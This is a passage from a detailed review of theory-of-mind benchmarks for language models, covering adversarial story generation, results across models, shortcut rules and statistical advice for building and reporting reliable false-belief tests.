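ToMi's program builds its stories at random. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, instead had a program search for stories that a particular model gets wrong. Like ToMi's program, theirs, called ExploreToM, records how each event changes the world and everyone's beliefs, but it has more kinds of event. Characters can salt an apple, carry it to another room or tell somebody about it in private. They can also watch in secret, or miss something because they are looking at their phones.

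The program adds three events at a time and tests the model on each partial story. It continues from the story *s* with the lowest value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s).

Here g(s) is the model's accuracy on first-order questions about the story so far. The second term, h(s), is 0.1 times the share of random continuations that would not have the requested number of characters and events. Suppose the model answers 40% of the questions correctly on one partial story, and 80% of the story's continuations would miss the requirements. The story's value is 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.48. Another story, with 45% accuracy and 10% of continuations missing the requirements, has a value of 0.45 + 0.01 = 0.46. The program continues from the second story because its value is lower.

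In 2024, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on stories in which people move objects between rooms as well as containers, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell to 0% on another type. These are each model's lowest results across 18 types of story. On a random sample of 1,000 questions, which also included second-order ones, the scores were much higher (in per cent):

| Stories selected against | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B |
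|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 68 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 61 | 32 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68 | 74 | 30 |

Each model did worst on the stories selected to be hard for it, so part of the difficulty comes from the selection. The search method mattered little. When Sclar and colleagues instead generated many stories at random and kept the hardest, Llama's accuracy was only two points higher.

A search for questions that a model gets wrong can also find weaknesses unrelated to theory of mind. About half of ExploreToM's questions have the same answer for every character, so they require state tracking but no comparison of characters' mental states. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions on which characters differ. The other two models showed the same pattern. The search may also help explain why short rules give the right answer to so many ExploreToM questions. If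 a model tends to name the wrong container in one kind of story, the search will collect stories of that kind, and a rule that always names the other container will do well.

The search could also have collected mislabelled questions, because a model that answers one correctly appears to have failed. This seems to have been rare, since 99% of the answers agreed with the key in a human check of 100 questions. Agreement dropped to 89% after a language model rewrote the stories as natural prose, so Sclar and colleagues use only the plain version for testing.

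Newer models do better on stories generated from the same rules but without the search. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) wrote such stories for 440 false-belief tasks, each with several questions. GPT-5 answered every question correctly in 77% of the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 84%. These results don't show how either model would do on stories chosen to be hard for it.

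### Conversations with linked questions

In FANToM, Kim and colleagues replaced narrated stories with small-talk conversations. People join and leave, and those who are away miss information. The questions are about what a person believes, who could answer a factual question, and who has access to a piece of information. The strictest score gives credit for a set of linked questions only if the model answers all of them correctly, much like ToMi's joint accuracy.

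GPT-4 had the best strict score in 2023, at 12.3%. In a 2026 rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The rerun used only 174 of the 870 sets, so a gap of a few points between these models could be due to chance. It also used a language model to grade the answers, whereas the original matched words and measured text similarity, so some of the improvement since 2023 may come from the change in grading.

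Some of the remaining errors are the kind the benchmark was designed to find. In one conversation, Josue talks about volunteering in Ecuador before Nathaniel joins, but Claude Opus 4.8 still treated Nathaniel as knowing about it. Other errors are less clear. Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who leaves. Nina then joins and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition. But if he has mistaken her for Elena, he would think she does, which is what the model answered.

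People score 87.5% on FANToM, but sources disagree about whether this is the strict score or an average over individual questions. The rerun treats it as the strict score, which would put GPT-5.5 about 20 points behind. Yi and colleagues treat it as an average and write that people score noticeably lower on the strict measure, which would make the gap smaller.

### Predicting and judging behaviour

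BigToM's stories often state that a character did not notice something. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) leaves such statements out. In one of its two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. To infer that Mary is unaware of the mould, the reader has to know that people can't see into a closed can.

Each story has three questions. Is Mary aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report them? If she pays, is that reasonable? Language models wrote 3,600 stories based on ten situations, such as shopping, health care and second-hand sales. Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three annotators all approved in every respect. These are some of the scores, in per cent, where guessing would give 50%:

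| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.1 | 32.9 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that the character in a story was unaware, but it judged the character's behaviour correctly in only 40% of the stories. Gu and colleagues conclude that models can infer a mental state without applying it.

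The awareness score is weaker evidence than it looks, because SimpleToM has no true-belief stories. The main character is always unaware, so a model that answers "no" every time gets 100%. This may explain why a one-billion-parameter model scored 30 points higher than the three-billion-parameter model in the same family. The correct judgement is always "reasonable", so GPT-4o, which scored 15.3%, called the behaviour unreasonable in about 85% of the stories.

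One possible reason is that models predict cautious reactions whenever a story mentions something dangerous or dishonest. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, even after reasoning step by step.

When Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. Wariness alone doesn't explain these gains. The reminder works much like BigToM's sentence about what the character noticed. The reminder helped GPT-4o less, raising its judgement score only to 42.2%. Chain-of-thought prompting raised both models' judgement scores to about 39%.

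### Forty-six kinds of task

Theory of mind covers more than beliefs about where things are. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adapts a wide range of psychologists' tests and adds some new ones. Its 8,513 items, in Chinese and English, are divided into 46 tasks about beliefs, emotions, desires, intentions, knowledge, perception and non-literal language. Each question has four options, and each model answers it five times with the options in different orders.

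GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80% overall, while the Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55%. For questions from tasks that earlier benchmarks covered, average scores across all 22 models clustered between 90% and 100%. Question averages on the new tasks varied much more, and many were below 60%.

Models scored lowest on working out what another person perceives. The median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, although human annotators agreed on every answer. GPT-5.1 got 96% on a task about hidden emotions but only 62% on one about the link between seeing and knowing, which children usually master earlier. Tong and colleagues suggest that basic perceptual reasoning is harder for language models than reasoning that seems more advanced to people.

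The test conditions may have contributed. Models had to answer immediately, without reasoning first, which is a particular disadvantage when they have to picture a scene from someone else's position. Tong and colleagues also couldn't get a language model to write new items for their spatial task, so they took five examples and had a script replace the nouns. The benchmark was meant to provide variety, but this task has the same weakness as templates, since a model that misunderstands one arrangement will fail many items.

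GPT-5.1 wrote most of the other items. When an annotator's answer differed from GPT-5.1's, the team reviewed the item and revised or discarded it. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it may also have removed some items that GPT-5.1 would have got wrong.

For models from late 2026, there are results on higher-order questions. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) has 1,800 questions about stories and dialogues, and its experiments used models available in September 2026 (scores in per cent):

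| Model | Chain of thought | SimToM | HopTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 59.4 | 57.6 | 71.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.7 | 40.8 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.6 | 40.7 | 72.3 |

SimToM, which shortens the story to what one character knows, had nearly solved ToMi with GPT-4. On the newer benchmark, it helped none of the four models and lowered Gemini's score by 17 points. HopTrace, another prompting method, brought all four to between 70% and 73%. The models still have trouble with harder nested questions, but these scores are probably not their best, because the main runs did not request extended thinking.

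### Choosing the same word

In all these tests, a model reads about people and answers questions. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had two copies of a model play a game instead. Each copy has a profession, both see the same four words in random order, and they win if they choose the same word without communicating. In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what each player knows about the other:

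| Condition | What the players know | Expected word |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Each knows the other's profession. | Stitches, which suits both |
| Asymmetric | The tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon. The surgeon doesn't know who the tailor is. | Scalpel |
| Zero knowledge | Neither knows the other's profession. | Bicycle, which suits neither |

Each player also knows how much the other knows. In the asymmetric game, the tailor should realise that the surgeon has no reason to think of fabric, and the surgeon should expect the tailor to allow for that.

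Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. The other 13 models, mostly small or medium-sized, typically scored 20–30% in the asymmetric condition. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in about 6% of games (1 in 16). In the zero-knowledge condition, most models almost always failed unless prompted to think about what the other player knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro had difficulty without that prompt.

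Rocca and colleagues found that models often misstated or ignored what the other player knew, or chose the word that suited their own profession. In many other failed games, the models described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose the wrong word.

Sometimes a word other than the expected one is also a sensible choice. A tailor who knows nothing about the other player can see "scalpel" on the list and guess that the other player is a doctor. "Stitches" then seems like a good word for both to choose, but Rocca and colleagues count a match on that word as accidental. They have a reason to be strict, because identical models can match without thinking about each other, for example by always choosing the first word in alphabetical order.

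This is a pilot study with ten scenarios, so each model plays only ten games for each combination of condition and prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios and classified the models' reasoning, and no people have played the game for comparison. The associations between words and professions may simply be the ones Gemini would make.

### PDDL-Mind: letting a program keep the record

In PDDL-Mind, described earlier, Yi and colleagues had a language model translate a story into actions and answer questions from a program's record of those actions. They built the system to distinguish errors in reading a story or tracking its events from errors in judging a character's mental state. It is named after the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation that specifies when each action is possible and what it changes. The program ignores impossible actions.

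In one story, Karen goes to the fridge, opens and closes it, then opens and closes the microwave. GPT-4o translated the first step as Karen moving from the kitchen *into* the fridge. The program ignored that action because a fridge isn't a room, and carried out the other four. The record then showed that she had seen a bag of chips in the microwave.

Yi and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks. MMToM-QA is about what someone looking around a flat believes or wants, MuMA-ToM has several people who act and talk, and FANToM has the conversations described above. They also tried two reduced versions. In one, the model had to write the rules for the actions itself. In the other, it received the translated actions but not the program's record. GPT-4o's scores, in per cent, were:

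| | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 61.4 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
| Model writes its own rules | 74.9 | 78.9 | 69.7 |
| Translated actions, no record | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
| Full system | 88.3 | 88.8 | 80.0 |
| People | 82.5 | 93.5 | 87.5 |

(A second comparison in the same paper gives 78.5% for the full system on FANToM. The chain-of-thought scores come from that comparison.)

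Translation alone accounts for more than half of the improvement on every benchmark. It added 38 points on MuMA-ToM, and the program's record added another nine. Newer models also improved, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rising from 69.4% to 90.9% on MMToM-QA and from 40.5% to 79.3% on FANToM.

A structured description doesn't always help. Yi and colleagues also tested Huang and colleagues' approach, in which the model describes the state of the world in its own words as the story goes on. This lowered GPT-4o's score on MMToM-QA from 61.4% to 36.0% but raised its score on FANToM to 70.9%.

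Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of GPT-4o's failures with the full system, 20 each from MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. In 13, the record was wrong or incomplete. For example, GPT-4o treated a kitchen cabinet as a room, so the program moved David into it. Since he was no longer in the kitchen, he couldn't open anything there, and the record stopped.

In the other 27, the record was correct but GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusion. In one of these, the question was whether Karen had been looking for chips or a remote control. She had seen the chips and left them, so the remote control was more likely. GPT-4o noted this but still chose the chips because nothing she had done pointed to a remote control.

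The full system gets about 12% of the questions on these two benchmarks wrong. If two thirds of those errors are failures of reasoning, such failures affect about 8% of all questions. Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mainly test whether models can read a story and keep track of events, and that only a small part tests belief reasoning. Because the two-thirds estimate is based on only 40 failures, the actual share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to four fifths. None of the 40 came from FANToM, where the system makes the most errors.

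### Who saw and heard what

The conclusion depends on whether working out what characters perceive counts as tracking events. Yi and colleagues' program records that a character who enters a room has seen everything visible there, that a character who opens a container has seen its contents, and that everyone present when somebody speaks has heard what was said.

For FANToM, the record comes close to supplying some of the answers. Some questions are about who has access to a piece of information, and the program lists what each person has heard. GPT-4o's score on these questions rose from 27.1% to 72.9%, which is good evidence that it has trouble keeping track of this by itself. But the questions were meant to test that ability, so the improvement doesn't show that they test something other than theory of mind.

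The argument works better for MMToM-QA's questions about goals, because the record shows what Karen saw but not what she wanted.

Testing GPT-4o with a record that kept positions but left out the lists of what people had seen and heard would help show why the task is difficult. If its scores stayed high, the difficulty would lie in ordinary state tracking, and if they fell, much of it would lie in perspective-taking. Yi and colleagues didn't test this, and their version without the record removes both kinds of information at once.

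Evidence from another benchmark, *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), suggests that access is a large part of the problem. Models had to write down what every character in a story believes, instead of answering a question about one of them. In one example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model can correctly say that Bob will look in the box but still be wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes.

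The best model's lists scored 61.6% on F1, which falls when a list omits correct beliefs or includes incorrect ones. Models were worse at assigning facts to particular characters than at listing the facts themselves. When they received the beliefs and only had to classify them, the best accuracy was 86%, and one of the main difficulties was deciding who had access to the information.

These scores measure agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the answer key for all 895 stories. Bawatneh and colleagues chose it by comparing several models with human annotations of 21 other stories. If Claude also has trouble with access, some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

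Yi and colleagues are probably right that only a small share of the failures on these benchmarks come from the final inference, from what a character knows to what she believes. Whether the rest are failures of theory of mind depends on whether the term includes perceptual access, and Ullman disagrees with Gandhi and colleagues about that.

Yi and colleagues also point out that their method needs stories that divide neatly into events. They compare this to looking at a Picasso portrait, where a person sees a face at once but an alien who had never seen a face might see only a collection of shapes. How many things a viewer has to keep track of depends on what the viewer already knows. A benchmark with a fixed list of actions avoids this problem because its events are defined in advance, but people in real conversations have to work out for themselves what counts as an event.

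### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Position*, arguing that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they only test whether a model can predict what others will do, which they call literal theory of mind. Functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to another agent's behaviour, is what matters in use. Psychologists can test people with questions because people who can predict someone's behaviour normally use the prediction when they decide what to do. Riemer and colleagues think we can't assume that language models do the same.

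Their main example is Rock, Paper, Scissors. The model plays 100 rounds against an opponent that always makes the same move, and also predicts the opponent's next move in a separate prompt. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measure literal ability by the share of moves the model predicts correctly. For functional ability they use regret, the number of points lost compared with the best possible play:

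regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where rₜ is the model's reward in round *t* and r*ₜ is the reward for the best response. Someone who always plays paper against rock has a regret of 0. Someone who plays at random averages 0 points per round, so the regret is 1 per round.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
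| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

Llama 2 70B predicted nearly every move but played little better than random. A simple program that keeps a table of what has worked did much better than all the language models.

This is clear evidence that a model can fail to act on its own predictions, but weaker evidence that it lacks theory of mind. An opponent that always plays rock has no changing beliefs to work out, and assuming it will repeat its last move correctly predicts 99 of its 100 moves. Any poor play also increases regret, whatever the cause. These objections would not trouble Riemer and colleagues, who use "theory of mind" to mean useful behaviour towards others, however the model produces it.

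The distinction has influenced later benchmarks. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls it the "knowing-doing gap", and *DialToM* (2026) has separate tasks for interpreting a dialogue and forecasting how it will continue. SimpleToM has a similar-sounding gap between awareness and behaviour, but its questions about what Mary will do would still count as literal in Riemer and colleagues' sense, because the model only has to predict her behaviour, not respond to it.

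*EnactToM* (2026) directly compares how well models answer questions about beliefs with how well they complete tasks in a simulated environment. On the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro averaged 63.3% on the questions but completed 6.7% of the tasks, and o3 averaged 52.5% and completed 5.0%. None of the seven models completed any hard task reliably over repeated runs. However, some gap would appear even if the models used all the information they had, because completing a task takes many correct steps and a belief question takes one correct answer.

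### The same tasks as questions and as actions

A fairer comparison would use tasks of matched difficulty. Slater and colleagues don't set out to answer Riemer and colleagues, but their experiment comes close to such a comparison. They reversed the usual false-belief test, so the model has to produce a belief in someone instead of recognising it. For example, it might have to make Liam believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model can move objects and send people in and out of rooms, but it can't persuade anyone by talking to them.

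For every such task, there is a matching story in which the same beliefs come about, with a question about each part of the result. The model passes only if it gets all of them right. These are the results for the 440 false-belief tasks:

| Model | Passed as questions | Passed as actions | Passed both | Passed neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 356 | 160 | 134 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 355 | 209 | 183 | 59 |
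| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 370 | 148 | 132 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | 338 | 350 | 276 | 28 |

Three of the models did much worse when they had to act. GPT-5 did about equally well in both conditions, at 77% and 80%, so the gap that Riemer and colleagues describe is not inevitable. GPT-5 was also the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, who used a click-and-drag display and had first passed two simple tasks of the same kind.

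This supports question-answering tests less than the totals suggest. If GPT-5's results on the two versions were unrelated, it would pass both on about 269 tasks (338 × 350 / 440), and it actually passed both on 276. Its success at answering questions about a particular situation is therefore a very weak predictor of whether it could bring that situation about. The link was somewhat stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 52% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and 31% of the others.

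Slater and colleagues defend simple, controlled tests for a different reason. When a test makes many demands at once, it is hard to tell which ability a success or failure depended on. They prefer to start with a simple task and add one demand at a time. Their matched design follows this principle because its questions and actions involve the same beliefs.

The characters in their tasks never act on their own and go wherever the model sends them. GPT-5 had to work out what they would see, but it never had to adapt to a partner whose behaviour it couldn't control, the ability Riemer and colleagues found missing in the older models.

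## How to build and report a more robust test

Bean and colleagues end their review with a checklist for benchmark builders, and Hu and colleagues, who are cognitive scientists, make recommendations for theory-of-mind tests. Their advice, together with the faults other researchers found in ToMi and BigToM, suggests a procedure for building a better set of false-belief stories. The order of the steps matters because the later ones take more work and have to be repeated if the builder finds a fault late.

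### Deciding what to test

A builder should first write down which inference the test is meant to measure. Of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% define what they measure, but nearly half of those definitions are contested. For theory of mind, Hu and colleagues want builders to specify the computation, meaning what the model has to work out and from what information. They cite BigToM as a good example, but its forward-belief questions can still be answered with a one-line shortcut, so the other steps are necessary even when the definition is clear.

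A test may require using what a person could see to infer where she thinks an object is. In an invented story, Priya leaves a contract in a tray and goes to lunch, and Tom moves it to a cabinet. The builder has to decide what Priya would see if she came back. ToMi never specifies this, so the answer is debatable in about a third of its stories. Describing the tray as open and the cabinet as having solid doors makes this clear without an extra sentence. The builder loses little beyond a few plots, because stories that leave unclear what a character can see have to be dropped.

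Hu and colleagues also ask test builders to list what a question requires besides theory of mind, such as remembering a long story or knowing that people can see through glass, and to add control questions for those requirements.

### One process for every story

The same program or prompt should generate both the true-belief and the false-belief stories, because separate generators leave patterns in the text that reveal the story type, as ToM-bAbI's did. The two versions of Priya's story can use the same sentences in a different order, with Tom moving the contract either before or after she goes to lunch.

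A model can also answer correctly by relying on where objects are usually kept. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. Reversing the move in half of the stories removes this clue, but it also produces some odd stories, such as one in which Anne leaves her fork in the bedroom.

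A generator makes it cheap to write many versions of a few scenarios, but such a test is less precise than its size suggests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with school mathematics problems. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a model's score varied between samples with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The textbook formula for the increase is

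√(1 + (V − 1)ρ),

where V is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same template. With Qiu's ρ of 0.74, ten variants give √7.66, or about 2.8. The measured increase was about 3.5, because the 100 templates came from a small pool, which made that score unusually steady. A version of the formula that allows for this predicted the increase almost exactly from a pilot with 15 of the original questions, although single pilots missed by up to 16%.

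Belief stories may have a very different ρ, which a builder can estimate with a similar pilot. Unless ρ is close to zero, a 400-story test is better built from 200 scenarios with two versions each than from 20 scenarios with 20 versions each. The extra scenarios take more work because somebody has to check that each one makes sense.

### Several questions about each story

Each story needs a memory question, a reality question and a question about each character's belief. Asking whether Priya saw Tom move the contract also helps separate mistakes about what she saw from mistakes about what she believes. Every question should go in a separate prompt, because Gu and colleagues found that a model's own answer about what a character knows can greatly improve its next answer.

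Asking several questions about the same story makes a test longer without making its score much more precise, because a model that misreads the story may get several of them wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how large this effect can be on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error, which measures how far a score is likely to be off by chance, was 0.44 points when the calculation treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when it allowed for shared passages.

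### Shortcuts first, then people

Builders should search for shortcuts next, because the search needs only a few hundred items and some calls to a language model. They should test rules proposed by a model, as in the audit by Zhong and colleagues, and also rules based on how their own generator builds stories. One such rule would check whether anybody leaves before the move, regardless of whom the question is about. If a rule scores well, the builders should rewrite the stories and search again. Zhong and colleagues found questions about intentions much harder to answer by rule than questions that need only state tracking. Adding some intention questions may therefore help, though people may disagree more about the answers.

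People should answer the items only after all rewriting is finished, since every rewrite makes their earlier answers useless. Hu and colleagues recommend measuring human performance instead of assuming it is perfect. They cite an experiment in which people, like models, did worse on altered stories similar to Ullman's.

The human baseline should come from people who didn't write the items. For *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,860 questions and reached 99.4% agreement after two rounds of discussing their disagreements. Twenty graduate students who had no part in this scored about 85%. Some of the difference must come from students' mistakes and some from unclear items, but the two figures aren't enough to tell how much each contributed. GPT-4 outscored the students on the false-belief stories, so an average person's score isn't a ceiling for models.

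A better estimate of the attainable maximum is the share of questions on which most independent readers choose the keyed answer, because occasional slips by individuals rarely change the majority. This is the most expensive step. With 200 stories, four questions per story and ten readers per question, it takes 8,000 answers, or 40 from each of 200 people. No reader should see both versions of a scenario.

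### Supplying part of the answer

Yi and colleagues propose that builders test their own benchmarks with and without a verified record of events. A useful version gives the model the story under three conditions: alone, with a record of where everything is, or with a list of what each character saw and heard. Comparing the two kinds of help separates state tracking from perspective-taking. Errors that remain with both kinds are the best evidence that a model has trouble inferring what a character believes from what that character knows.

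This step takes little work when a program generates the stories, because the program already has both records, but somebody has to label every sentence in stories written by people or language models.

### A private set and a rule for retirement

Builders should keep some scenarios private to check later whether models do worse on them than on the public ones. All versions of a scenario should be on the same side of the split. Qiu first split the mathematics templates within each difficulty level, and most of the original questions in the pilot then appeared in the held-out set at another level. Similarly, publishing the version in which Priya sees the move would give away most of the version in which she doesn't.

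A private test set may not stay private. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which a company updates its model on the items it failed, which raises the score without changing how the model reasons. They recommend testing frozen models, ideally open ones, which a builder can run without sending the items to anyone. To test a closed model, a builder can generate a new set each time, but items from the same generator will have the same shortcuts. Some of the private scenarios should therefore have different plots, and these need human answers too.

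Before seeing the first results, builders should also decide what would count as saturation. One sign is that the best model's score is statistically indistinguishable from the human maximum. Another is that the best model makes so few mistakes that no later model could be shown to be better.

### A score report for 200 invented stories

Suppose a test has 100 scenarios like Priya's, each in a true-belief and a false-belief version. Every story has four questions: where the contract was in the beginning, where it is now, where Tom will look for it and where Priya will look. The best shortcut that the builders found is to name the first container if the question contains "beginning" and the last one otherwise. All the figures in this report are invented:

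| Measure | Model | 95% interval | Best shortcut | Most readers agree with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's belief, true-belief version (100) | 94% | 88–97% | 100% | 99% |
| Priya's belief, false-belief version (100) | 70% | 60–78% | 0% | 95% |
| Both versions right (100 pairs) | 66% | 56–75% | 0% | 94% |
| All four questions right (200 stories) | 81% | 74–86% | 50% | 96% |
| Plain average (800 questions) | 95% | 92–97% | 88% | 99% |

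(The last two intervals assume a correlation of 0.2 between answers about the same scenario. By the formula above, the 800 questions are then worth 800 / 2.4, or about 333 independent ones.)

The plain average makes the test look nearly saturated, with the model four points short of the human maximum. But the shortcut, which ignores what anyone knows, gets 88% on the same measure because three of the four questions don't depend on Priya's view.

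The paired results lead to a different conclusion. The model got both versions right in 66% of scenarios, and even the top of the interval is 19 points below the human maximum. Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right and the shortcut would get none, so guessing is the baseline to beat here. In 28 scenarios the model was right only when Priya saw the move, in four it was right only when she didn't, and in two it got both versions wrong, so it mainly errs by naming the contract's current location.

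A second model that got 82% on each version of Priya's question, and did as well as the first model on the other questions, would have the same average of 95%. It could get as many as 82% of the pairs right. If a report gave only the average, the two models would look equal.

Joint accuracy is less revealing here than in ToMi because one rule correctly answers all four questions in every true-belief story, and so gets half of the stories right. Test builders should report the best shortcut's score on each measure to show which measures it can inflate.

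### Three items out of 249

Only 16.0% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These matter when scores are near the ceiling, where the difference between two methods can be a few items. On the 249 BigToM items that Kim and colleagues kept after human annotation, GPT-4o answered 244 correctly by itself (98.0%) and 247 with their weighted hypotheses and chain of thought (99.2%).

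The usual 95% interval for a share p of n items is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). For the higher score it runs from 98.1% to 100.3%, which is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For a perfect score, it gives an interval of zero width, as if there were no uncertainty at all. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Among the alternatives they recommend is Wilson's interval, which is also the one in the invented report:

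[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

It gives 95.4% to 99.1% for GPT-4o alone and 97.1% to 99.8% with the added method. Miller recommends the usual formula for tests with many questions, where the two give nearly the same result.

Both set-ups answered the same items, so overlapping intervals don't quite settle the comparison. Miller advises comparing the results question by question, which removes the noise from some items being harder than others. In the case most favourable to the new method, it corrected three of GPT-4o's five mistakes and added none. If the two set-ups were equally good, all three differences would favour the same one 25% of the time (2 × (1/2)³). If they made entirely different mistakes, five by GPT-4o and two by the new method, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 45% of the time. Both probabilities are far above the usual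 5% threshold.

A perfect score wouldn't have been enough either. Correcting all five mistakes gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, so no model could show by this statistical test that it is better than GPT-4o on these 249 items. The same calculation suggests replacing a benchmark once the best model misses five items or fewer. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 98.0% and 99.2%, a benchmark would need roughly 650 independent items, even if the better model never missed an item that the other got right.

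Scores also vary between runs of the same model. *A Python Library for Statistically Rigorous Comparison of Language Model Evaluations*, which introduces *evalci* (2026), notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller suggests asking each question several times and averaging. If the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, a second answer to each reduces the variance of the score by a third. More repeats can bring the total reduction to at most two thirds, and reducing the variance further requires more questions.

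Gu and colleagues give a 95% interval for every score on SimpleToM, which is still unusual. They calculated the intervals as if the 1,147 stories were independent, but the stories cover only ten situations, and scores varied widely between them. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow for claims about everyday situations in general.

### Clear stories or natural ones

Stating what a character can see removes part of the inference and may also mislead. Hu and colleagues add sentences such as "She cannot taste what is in the bag" to Ullman's story about the transparent bag. The sentences are true, but people expect a storyteller to mention only what matters, so a reader may take them as a hint that Sam has to rely on the label. In an item from Shapira and colleagues' test, a hard drive holds audio files but is "confusingly" labeled as video. An engineer should know what is on it because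 her boss tells her, but the word "confusingly" suggests that somebody is about to make a mistake.

Gu and colleagues kept words like "see" and "notice" out of their stories to make them natural. A test builder with the resources for two versions can write each scenario with and without a sentence stating what the character sees or notices. The difference between the two scores shows how much trouble the model has inferring perceptual access. This works only if people answer the natural version reliably, which can be checked against the human answers.

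### Agreement or difficulty

Filtering by agreement tends to remove hard items along with faulty ones, as with BigToM's 249 items. Gu and colleagues kept a story only if it passed twelve judgements, with three annotators each approving it on four questions. If each judgement had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound story, only 0.95¹², or 54%, of the sound stories would survive. In fact, 32% of all stories survived, so a builder with similar standards has to write about three stories for each one kept.

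A builder can score the disputed items separately instead of discarding them. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) object that current benchmarks always assume a single correct answer, and Bean and colleagues recommend measures that reflect real variation in people's judgements. If seven in ten readers think Noor knows about the almond milk, the builder can ask the model for a probability and compare it with 70%. Someone still has to read the disputed items to find and remove clear mistakes in the answer key.

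### Listed options or free answers

Chen, Wu and colleagues chose multiple choice for ToMBench because marking free answers by hand is expensive and inconsistent. For most models, they also presented the options in five different orders and scored the most frequent choice, to guard against a preference for, say, option A. Bean and colleagues reply that multiple-choice formats "can be gamed and rarely reflect real-world use cases".

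For stories about locations, the conflict between free answers and automatic marking is easy to reduce. The question "In which container will Priya look?" rules out the name of a room without listing the containers, and a program can mark the reply. The builder should compare a sample of the program's marks with a person's. Formatting can greatly affect scores. Kim and colleagues had to give reasoning models extra instructions on answer format, and report significantly lower scores without them. Questions about actions or motives are harder to mark automatically, so a builder may have to keep the answer options for those and run a smaller free-answer version as a check.

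### Control or realism

Wagner and colleagues divide theory of mind into two steps. A person first decides whether a situation calls for thinking about someone's mind, and how many levels deep, and then works out what that person believes. They argue that benchmarks test only the second step because the question reveals the answer to the first. To check, they had models state how many levels deep each question in Hi-ToM and FANToM goes. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at this, although it answers many of the questions incorrectly.

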